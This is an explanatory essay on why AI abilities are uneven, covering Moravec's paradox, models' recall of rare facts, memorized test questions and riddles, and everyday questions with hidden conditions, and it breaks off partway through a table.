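The main criticism of Moravec's paradox centers on tasks that are hard for both people and machines. In January 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plot the results.

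Narayanan argues that AI researchers generalize about what is easy and hard for machines from only the tasks that interest them. Some of these are tasks that people do easily and machines can't yet do, such as playing soccer, which make good targets. Others are tasks that machines do much better than people, such as searching the web, which are useful. Nobody is impressed by a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both people and machines, and few serious researchers work on problems where nobody makes progress.

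The table shows how this could mislead them. The examples are Narayanan's, but the numbers are invented. Each cell shows how many tasks of that kind researchers discuss, out of the total.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing tic-tac-toe: 10 of 300 | Playing soccer: 100 of 100 |
| Hard for people | Searching the web: 100 of 100 | Predicting stock prices: 10 of 300 |

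Across all 800 tasks, 75% of the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines, compared with 25% of the tasks that are hard for people. Among the 220 tasks that researchers discuss, those figures are 9% and 91%.

For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

This gives a correlation of +0.5 across all tasks and −0.82 across the tasks that researchers discuss. If researchers ignored the top-left and bottom-right cells completely, the correlation across the tasks they discuss would be exactly −1, whatever it was across all tasks.

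Narayanan's argument explains how the paradox could seem true if it were false, but it doesn't give the real numbers in the cells. Where researchers have measured difficulty for both people and models, tasks that are harder for people are often harder for models too, as with METR's software tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared how long people took to make difficult content moderation decisions with how much reasoning six models wrote about the same decisions. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.93.

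*CogToM* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people think and feel. On most kinds of question, the models answered correctly about as often as two human experts agreed on the answer. On one cluster of questions, however, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time and the models averaged only 30% to 80%. *CogToM* presents this cluster as an example of Moravec's paradox, but it was the exception in the results.

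These findings are strong evidence against the broad version of the paradox. They are weaker evidence against the original, because each compares tasks within one kind of work, while Moravec compared different kinds. Sums and pictures that people find harder can also be harder for a machine, even if the machine finds the hardest sum easier than the easiest picture.

### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

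Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in narrow domains with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed elsewhere. Narayanan wrote that in open-ended domains like law and scientific research, AI reasoning that could replace human expertise was "still very much unsolved". He added that much of his writing is based on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth.

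In mathematics, that idea proved wrong within the year, when models helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had attempted without success for generations. Mathematics is a broad field, and it has fixed rules for checking a proof but none for finding one. This weakens a reply that Narayanan could make, that mathematics is a closed domain like chess.

His claim about law has held up better. In November 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that lawyers, architects and salespeople were using AI, but that it didn't seem close to transforming their professions the way it was transforming mathematics and programming. METR's failure to get useful new AI tests from models suggests that AI isn't close to transforming scientific research either.

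However, Lee's evidence is about how much the legal profession has changed rather than how often models fail at legal reasoning. Narayanan himself stresses that new abilities take many years to spread through an economy. Law firms could be changing slowly because models reason badly about law or because firms adopt every new technology slowly, and Lee's observation is consistent with both.

Both writers offer explanations that don't involve evolution. Narayanan suggests that a model can get quick and accurate feedback on millions of chess games, but not on millions of legal arguments. Lee argues that models become superhuman at a task when developers can reproduce it in a training environment, which is easy for coding and very hard for work that involves other people.

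### The best reply for Moravec

The best defense of Moravec comes from the history of computer vision, which Narayanan presents as a point against the paradox. Narayanan writes that people stopped using vision as a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines after object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough dated from before *Mind Children*. They took so long to succeed because they needed graphics processors, chips that do many calculations in parallel.

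Moravec argued something close to this in 1976. He thought vision was hard because it needed enormous amounts of computation, so he expected machines to get better at it as they got faster. The selection argument doesn't affect this claim either, because the number of calculations needed to find the edges in a picture doesn't depend on which tasks researchers like to discuss.

Still, raw speed no longer explains the pattern. Moravec estimated in 2000 that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion calculations per second. Erdil puts the figure between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion and considers a single Nvidia H100 AI chip similar to the brain in raw power. Yet Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, found AI's progress in the physical world mostly confined to test facilities and demo videos. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks,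 which would fit with evolution having refined them.

Moravec's own forecasts show that the paradox does little to predict which abilities machines will gain next. In the preface to his 1998 book, he admitted that the household robots he had hoped for a decade earlier still didn't exist. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he expected robots to develop in roughly the order that animals had, with minds like a lizard's first, then a mammal's, then a small primate's, and humanlike abstract reasoning last. Instead, machines were doing research mathematics before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen.

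Moravec has acknowledged part of this. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on the track he predicted. But he had expected people to build advanced AI from modules programmed for particular abilities. He hadn't foreseen that neural networks would learn those abilities from data, or that they would so quickly be able to pass for a person in conversation.

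### What the paradox can predict

Erdil's forecast has been more accurate. AI became good at mathematics and programming before plumbing, as he expected. But his forecast also relied on how much training data was available, so its success doesn't show that the evolutionary part of his argument is correct.

Evolutionary age is much less useful for finer distinctions. Law and mathematics are both very recent skills with huge written records, but by Lee's account AI has transformed only one of them. Ranking tasks by age can even put them in the wrong order of difficulty. Walking is hundreds of millions of years older than hammering, yet robots can learn to walk in a simulation much more easily than to hammer a nail, because a floor is easier to simulate than a tool moving in a hand.

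Moravec's argument holds up only as a warning that a task feeling effortless to people is no evidence that a machine can do it. It is also no evidence that a machine will fail, though people who rely on the popular version of the paradox treat it that way. Someone who assumed in 2010 that machines would keep failing to recognize objects in photographs, because people do it without thinking, would have been wrong within a few years.

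People who design tests for AI agents have learned this by trial and error. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing tests for agents that use text commands, recommends starting with what is hard for a human expert, but warns that agents don't always find the same things hard. An agent can get completely stuck in an interactive text menu that people find straightforward. The guide advises running models on each task before deciding how difficult it is, because tasks that designers expect to be hard often turn out to be easy, or the reverse.

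## Why do models struggle with knowledge that is rare in their training data?

A model learns a fact mainly by seeing it many times, so it can find an unremarkable fact harder than one that seems advanced to people. A biologist who studies one species of limpet may know the ten papers about it almost by heart, while a model trained on the same papers gets most of the details wrong. The same model can probably list the steps by which cells turn sugar into energy, which students struggle to learn, because thousands of textbooks, lecture notes and web pages describe them.

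This probably helps explain why models did so well on the medical licensing questions that students found hardest. Licensing exams cover established medicine, which medical texts repeat often. The models may also have trained on some of the questions.

### How a model learns a fact

Each time a passage in the pretraining data states a fact, training pushes the model's parameters slightly towards making that fact more probable. Training on billions of other passages then pushes the same parameters for other reasons, and can undo some of the progress. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on facts that appear rarely in training data, or long-tail knowledge. It explains that the average push towards a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, so a fact in one of every billion passages gets a thousandth of the push of a fact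 in one of every million.

Badhe and colleagues also describe how common facts distort rare ones. A model has far more facts to store than separate places to store them, so common and rare facts share parameters. A generic guess is also often good enough during training. If a passage about an obscure person in 18th-century France breaks off just before their occupation, the model can keep its average error low by predicting "peasant".

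Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how often a fact must appear in training for a small model to learn it. They wrote short biographies of 20,000 invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer, and mixed them into web text to make a billion-token training set. Some people appeared once and others up to 256 times. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and its recall rose from 20% to 80% as appearances increased from about 10 to 100. The model had only about 42 million parameters, so these thresholds don't carry over to the models behind ChatGPT.

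Lu and Zhang then repeated the training with coarser arithmetic, which takes less computing. The model's average error on ordinary text rose by only about 2%, but a fact had to appear about 50% more times before the model learned it. Rare facts make up so little of the text that a developer who checks only the average error could easily miss this.

Repetition matters most for facts that a model can't work out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts from a 2024 theory by the computer scientists Kalai and Vempala. The publication date of *The Shining*, 1977, is arbitrary, so a model has to store it. The fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 is systematic. It follows from a rule, so a model can get it right without ever having seen those two numbers together.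 The steps of a mathematical proof also follow from rules, which is one reason a model can prove a new theorem and still get the opening year of a local bridge wrong.

The same theory helps explain why models make up answers about obscure subjects. Kalai and Vempala considered a model whose probabilities match its training data well, where each training document states one fact. They proved that, under some further assumptions, the share of the model's statements that are false will be at least roughly the share of documents whose fact appears in no other document. If that share is a fifth, about a fifth or more of the model's statements will be false. Developers can reduce this by training the model to respond with "I don't know."

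### Evidence that frequency matters

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) provided the first clear evidence in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

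Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are simply harder by looking at how well people answered one set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest related documents in the training data. However, they had the relevant text in front of them, so the result shows that the questions weren't confusing but doesn't measure how well people remember obscure facts.

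In a better test, the researchers deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training set, and trained a second model on the rest. It did much worse than the original on questions that had lost many documents. The two models were about equally bad on questions that had only a few relevant documents to begin with. This is strong evidence that the documents themselves caused the better answers.

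How often a fact appears in the training data predicts a model's average recall well, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will recall any single fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed an open model called OLMo-7B through its training and tested it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. In the last version tested, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of recalling it. The best frequency cut-off for predicting recall of individual English facts was 108 documents, which gave the right prediction for 82% of them. OLMo-7B recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate.

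A well-known subject can also have obscure facts. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models up to 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. For little-known places and institutions, models got names right 30% of the time and founding or opening years 26% of the time. For the best-known ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Thousands of pages may include a famous bridge's name, but only a few include the year it opened.

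Bojie Li found that models recognized researchers in programming languages 44% of the time and researchers in computer architecture 18% of the time, although the architecture researchers had slightly more citations on average. Li suggests this is because fields like programming languages have more tutorials, blog posts and course materials, which repeat researchers' names and ideas. If so, a model's knowledge of an expert depends more on how much people write about the expert's work than on how difficult the work is.

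Frequency also affects which version of a disputed fact a model gives. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) looked at facts on which published accounts differ. The more web documents supported one account over the other, the more often models gave only that one.

### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 of the results. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. A program compared each reference's title, authors, year and other details with real publications, and another model judged whether it was relevant. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get a recall quality between 0 and 1.

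They fitted this formula to 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(α × log₁₀ P + β × log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The fitted values α = 1.48 and β = 0.46 set how strongly size and frequency affect recall, and γ = −5.19 moves the whole curve up or down. σ is the logistic function from the time-horizon formula.

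In the middle, the curve is roughly a straight line. Quality rises by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in topic frequency, and by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters in most of the model families. If a model scores 0.60 on a topic with a million published works, it would score about 0.60 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.36 on a topic with a thousand works, which is three tenfold steps down. A model a tenth of the size would score about 0.60 − 0.22 = 0.38 on the original topic. So making a topic a thousand times rarer lowers the score about as much as making the model ten times smaller. The full formula gives nearly the same trade-off, since 3 × 0.46 = 1.38, which is close to 1.48.

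Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. Models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23, so much of the remaining variation presumably comes from how developers chose their data and trained their models.

The incorrect references from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, suggest that it had stored very little. It gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book with different years. Larger models could recall less famous work. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B cited correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

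The effect of frequency may be partly due to the task itself. A model asked for ten works on climate change can pick the ten most famous out of more than a million. Ten works on rural dropout prevention would be almost a third of everything published on the topic, so a specialist would also find that request harder. S therefore reflects both how often a model has seen a topic and how many good answers exist, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two.

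Topic frequency also matters less for the largest models, except for the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. But across all 24 topics, the correlation between its scores and topic frequency was only 0.02, because it did well on nearly everything. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

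Better training methods don't seem to reduce the size a model needs to be to know rare facts. Bojie Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models knew no more obscure facts than older models of the same size. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that require reasoning, rose by about two percentage points a month for models of a fixed size. If developers can keep improving reasoning without making models larger, but can't do the same for factual knowledge, newer models will have more uneven abilities than older models of the same size.

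### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, separated these possibilities by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact like this, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia text, typically about 100 words, and stopped just before the answer. The model had to continue the text or, in another version, answer a question that replaced the last sentence. The fact counted as stored if the model answered either version correctly most of the time without writing out its reasoning. The researchers reasoned that a model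 is most likely to produce a stored fact in the context where it saw the fact during pretraining.

To test recall, the researchers removed the surrounding text and asked four questions. Two asked, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model had to answer all four correctly most of the time.

By these measures, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. With written reasoning, models designed for it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but hadn't recalled directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. These questions don't require multi-step deduction, so the reasoning probably works mainly by bringing up related details that help the model reach the fact. Calderon and colleagues compare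 this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue.

For the leading models, most of the difference between rare and popular facts was in recall. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without written reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
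| Stored facts recalled with written reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and, without written reasoning, could recall 63.3% of those, or about 60% of all the rare facts. For popular facts, the overall figure was 84%. If the model had stored rare facts as reliably as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would have risen only to 63%.

Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the study defines them. A model passes the storage test if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but passes the recall test only if it succeeds on all four questions. The recall questions also run in both directions, and models do worse going from the club to the band than from the band to the club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But in multiple-choice versions, the reverse questions were no harder for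 any of the models, so they could recognize answers they couldn't produce.

Training after pretraining may also affect recall. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that models can recall more facts before they are trained to follow instructions than after.

Wikipedia is an unusually favorable source because developers tend to prioritize it and many other websites copy or paraphrase it. Even its least-viewed pages cover subjects that somebody considered worth an article. The 95–98% figure is therefore weak evidence about expert knowledge that appears only in a few technical reports or a thesis.

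Bojie Li's test gets closer to that kind of knowledge by asking, for example, about computer scientists who have 10 to 50 citations. At the most obscure level, the leading models answered only about 22–28% of questions correctly. Written reasoning helped most with moderately obscure questions and made no difference at this level, as one would expect if the models had never stored the facts. But the scores are low partly because Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

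### When the right answer is an unlikely one

How often something appears in the training data can affect how well a model does a task, even when the model has all the information it needs. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". A person can decode a message one letter at a time, with little more effort for nonsense than for a sensible sentence.

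*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, on such ciphers. The model decoded 92% of them correctly when the answer was very probable text and 47% when it was very improbable. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what goes wrong:

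P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the cipher, and the second is how common that answer is as text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so it doesn't matter how common the answers are. But if a model decodes unreliably, the correct answer might fit only 20 times better than a wrong one. If that wrong answer is 100 times more common, it will be five times as probable as the correct one.

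How common a task is can matter, as well as how probable its answer is. Internet users often hide jokes and spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, while a shift of 12 is rare. o1 did about equally well on both shifts when the answer was very probable text, but it did worse on the rare shift when the answer was less probable. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift was more likely than any other, but each model strongly favored some shifts.

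Clear instructions can help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) had models work from instructions that explained the method, including what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. Accuracy improved most on the uncommon shifts.

A model can fail at even a very easy problem if similar problems are rare in its training data. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on solutions to a million randomly scrambled 15-puzzles, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new random puzzles, but when Bhatia gave it a puzzle one move from finished, it made several wrong moves and then tried an impossible one. Only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data most likely contained no puzzle that started that close. Every solution ends with such positions,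 but the training text included only the starting board and the moves, not the boards in between.

This model's difficulty ordering is nearly the reverse of a person's, because a person learns the easy puzzles first and builds up to the hard ones. The model is tiny and was trained on one game, while large models see much more varied data. But training data may also explain why chatbots advised Anuradha Weeraman to walk to the repair shop and leave his car at home, since the usual answer when people ask whether to walk or drive 50 meters is to walk.

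The o1 results are two years old, and later evidence on improbable text is mixed. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. On hard questions about very complex sentences, written reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. On easy questions, it helped Claude far more with the implausible sentences, but Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible ones. A current model with access to tools can avoid the problem with ciphers by running a few lines of code.

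### What search can and can't repair

A search tool lets a model read a fact instead of recalling it. Kandpal and colleagues gave some older models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to each question. Accuracy rose greatly, especially for rare facts, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had when they could read the text. When a simple search program had to find the passages, the models still improved no matter how common the fact was, although the program's success depended slightly on how common it was.

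When a model is given the right text, it may not matter much whether the subject is familiar. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and compared how well a model answered questions about each version. The drop in accuracy had no clear relationship to how often the real names appeared in the training data. The comparison used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, so the evidence is weak.

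For very rare topics, search is also much cheaper than building a model with tens of trillions of parameters, but it helps only if the model uses it. In Bojie Li's test, models gave a wrong year in 37–47% of their answers to questions about when something was founded or opened. Models that produce a plausible date so readily may not search for the correct one.

The model also has to search for the right thing. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's symptoms. Searching for the disease's name would bring up a full description, but a model that never considers the disease won't search for it. Searching for the symptoms might work if they are distinctive, but otherwise it will bring up more common diseases.

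Even with the right text, a model may still give the answer it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models text that contradicted what they had learned about countries' capitals. Of these, 17 gave the learned answer more often for countries that appear frequently in training data. Search may therefore be least reliable when a well-known fact has recently changed. The wording of the question sometimes mattered even more, changing how often one model gave the learned answer by up to 95 percentage points.

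Search doesn't help with the cipher or the sliding puzzle, because the model already has all the information it needs. It also can't find what nobody has published. Much of what specialists know appears only in unpublished notes or conversations with colleagues, or has never been put into words.

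## When does remembering an answer help a model, and when does it mislead?

Repetition in the training data helps a model recall facts and also teaches it the answers to particular questions. In one well-known riddle, six people each take one of the six eggs in a basket, yet one egg is still in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. Most people need some time to think of that, but a model that has seen the riddle often enough can repeat the answer without solving it.

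If only five people each take an egg from a basket of six, a child can say why one is left. A model that relies on memory may still answer that the last person took the basket. So memorization can help a model with hard questions, but it can also mislead the model when an easy question looks like a famous one with a different answer.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because people post exam questions and worked solutions on the web. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from task contamination, in which a model has trained on a test's practice examples but not on the test questions. A model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems can probably solve the next by habit, while one that has seen only three may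 have to reason its way through the fourth.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes contamination in a benchmark where models fix real bugs in public software projects. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Models trained on a problem were also more likely to solve it, because they had information that the tests required but the description left out.

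OpenAI reviewed the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, about 28% of the total, and found that at least 59% of those tasks had tests that rejected working solutions, according to the Chinese version of the statement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026). A good programmer who was new to the project could easily fail such a task, while a model that remembered the original fix would pass.

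Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in a model's answers. One method is to show the model a multiple-choice question with one wrong option hidden, tell it which option is correct, and ask for the exact wording of the hidden one. A student who understands the subject can pick the right answer but can't know which wrong answers the examiner made up, so an exact match suggests that the model saw the question in training.

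Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this on 513 questions from MMLU, a public test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Five of the six models reproduced the exact hidden option 13% to 21% of the time. Some of these were probably guesses, since a person who sees the options 10, 20 and 40 might guess the missing one is 30. But many wrong options are whole phrases, and nobody is likely to guess those word for word.

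The same five models did much better at restoring a word missing from the question itself, succeeding 50% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence of memorization, because a model can often infer the missing word from the rest of the sentence. Reddy and Karmakar combined this test with a looser version of the first one and concluded that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization, which is probably much too high.

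Another method is to alter known questions and see whether a model's score falls. Reddy and Karmakar used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reword 100 MMLU questions, replacing the names of people and things with descriptions while keeping the answers the same. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall on its own rewordings, but Llama 3.3's and Qwen3's each fell by almost 15 percentage points.

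That fall could have other causes. An indirect description can make a question harder for anyone, and no people answered the reworded versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% even on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%, so something probably went wrong in running or scoring it. Altered questions are more informative when the correct answer changes too, because a model that relies on memory will give the old answer.

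### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University used this approach to compare models with people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the near-copy he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle.

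Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, each time in a new conversation. They had to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation, without writing out any reasoning first. One hundred people also answered six questions each, three riddles and three near-copies, with no time limit. The researchers accepted any answer that made logical sense, even if it wasn't the one they had in mind.

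Researchers measured memorization by giving each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. All nine models could do this for a riddle about an echo. The table shows five of the models.

| | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Accuracy on real riddles | Accuracy on near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
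| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Average of all nine models | 25% | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Across both kinds of question, the models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%, so the overall score alone would not have shown the difference. Looking for a trick that wasn't there accounted for 90.8% of the models' mistakes on near-copies. People's mistakes on the real riddles were more varied, with 57.6% coming from taking the question literally.

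The recall test gives direct evidence that memory can both help and mislead a model. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the near-copy were only 0.76 times as high. For example, an 85% chance of solving the riddle would rise to about 89%, while a 50% chance of solving the near-copy would fall to about 43%.

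These effects are small compared with the 34-point gap between the models' two averages. Llama recalled very few of the riddles and still got only half of the near-copies right. So most of the models' mistakes on near-copies probably come from having learned a more general pattern, that questions worded like riddles have clever answers.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that this habit is reasonable, since almost every question of this kind on the internet does have a trick. They reply that the models still failed to check whether a trick was needed. Their reply is convincing for the eggs and the cowboy, but less so for some other questions. One near-copy asks what has keys and can open locks, and the expected answer is a locksmith. People would only ask that as a riddle, so it makes sense to look for a clever answer.

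The comparison with people also has two weaknesses. People saw riddles and near-copies in one sitting, so they could notice that some questions had no trick, while the models saw each question on its own. The researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the 50.5% measures how hard the riddles are to solve from scratch, which many of the models didn't have to do.

A model can remember a riddle without misusing it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles, but Claude looked for a trick in about 78% of the near-copies and Gemini in about 3%. Something in how Google trained Gemini must have taught it to notice the change, though the experiment can't show what.

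### Does written reasoning help?

The models in the Princeton experiment had to answer immediately, so they had little chance to catch their mistakes. Two studies from 2025 gave altered puzzles to models that reason in writing before answering, and the results differ.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level. In one pair, the original problem has two cars start 300 kilometers apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometers per hour, so they meet after 300 / (60 + 70) ≈ 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

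DeepSeek-R1, a model that always reasons before answering, scored 86.5% on the original problems and 22.7% on the altered ones. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the clearest comparison because it can run with or without written reasoning. It solved 25.1% of the altered problems with reasoning and 26.8% without, so reasoning made almost no difference.

Someone who reads that two cars are driving apart and will meet might assume that the writer made a mistake. To check whether the models were doing the same, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's to only 26.3%. Correcting supposed mistakes therefore explains some of o1's failures but very few of DeepSeek-R1's.

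The second study, *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), found a larger benefit from reasoning. It used 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the altered versions, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers also ran as a reasoning model, scored 58.4%, compared with 48.3% for the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

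These comparisons are between different models, so written reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap. The best model still failed about 40% of the altered puzzles, although leading models solved nearly all the originals. Written reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that a puzzle has changed, but it helps only if the model checks the details before starting on the familiar solution.

### The car-wash question

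In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, the same mistake chatbots had made about Anuradha Weeraman's repair shop.

Unlike the riddles, this question probably wasn't one the models had memorized, though they may have learned the usual answer for short distances. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Says Walk* with seven open models, whose exact probabilities for each answer are available. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop.

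Their score, s, is the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive", so a positive score favors walking. If a model fully took into account that the car has to be there, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, all seven models roughly followed this pattern:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a negative number that stays about the same at every distance. The models' preference for walking weakened as distance increased on both kinds of trip, and the need to bring the car lowered it only somewhat. At 10 meters, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash, and even +4.9 makes "walk" about 130 times as probable as "drive". Qwen3-32B began to recommend driving to the car wash only when it was about two kilometers away.

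Only one of the seven models, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to a nearby car wash. But it barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, with a score of +0.9, so a small shift toward driving was enough to change its answer. Its success on the car-wash question therefore doesn't show that it handled the hidden condition any differently from the others.

Li and colleagues then gave 14 models 142 everyday questions with hidden conditions of various kinds. When the condition was that someone had to bring an object, like the car, average accuracy was 61.5%. For the other kinds, such as a shop being closed or a sofa being too heavy to carry, it was between 82% and 93%.

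### Scoring questions in pairs

A model can get such questions right without noticing the hidden condition. Suppose it has learned that "drive" is the safe answer whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. It will be right about washing the car, but it will also tell someone to drive 50 meters to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model with this default would get full marks on a test that contains only questions with a hidden condition.

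Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words at most. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. The change removes the hidden condition and reverses the sensible answer. They scored each model's selectivity:

S = p(present) − p(absent)

Selectivity is p(present) − p(absent), where p(present) is how often the model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when the condition applies, and p(absent) is how often it does so when the condition doesn't apply. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chooses driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always chooses walking scores 0 − 0 = 0.

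| | Cautious option when the condition applies | Cautious option when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
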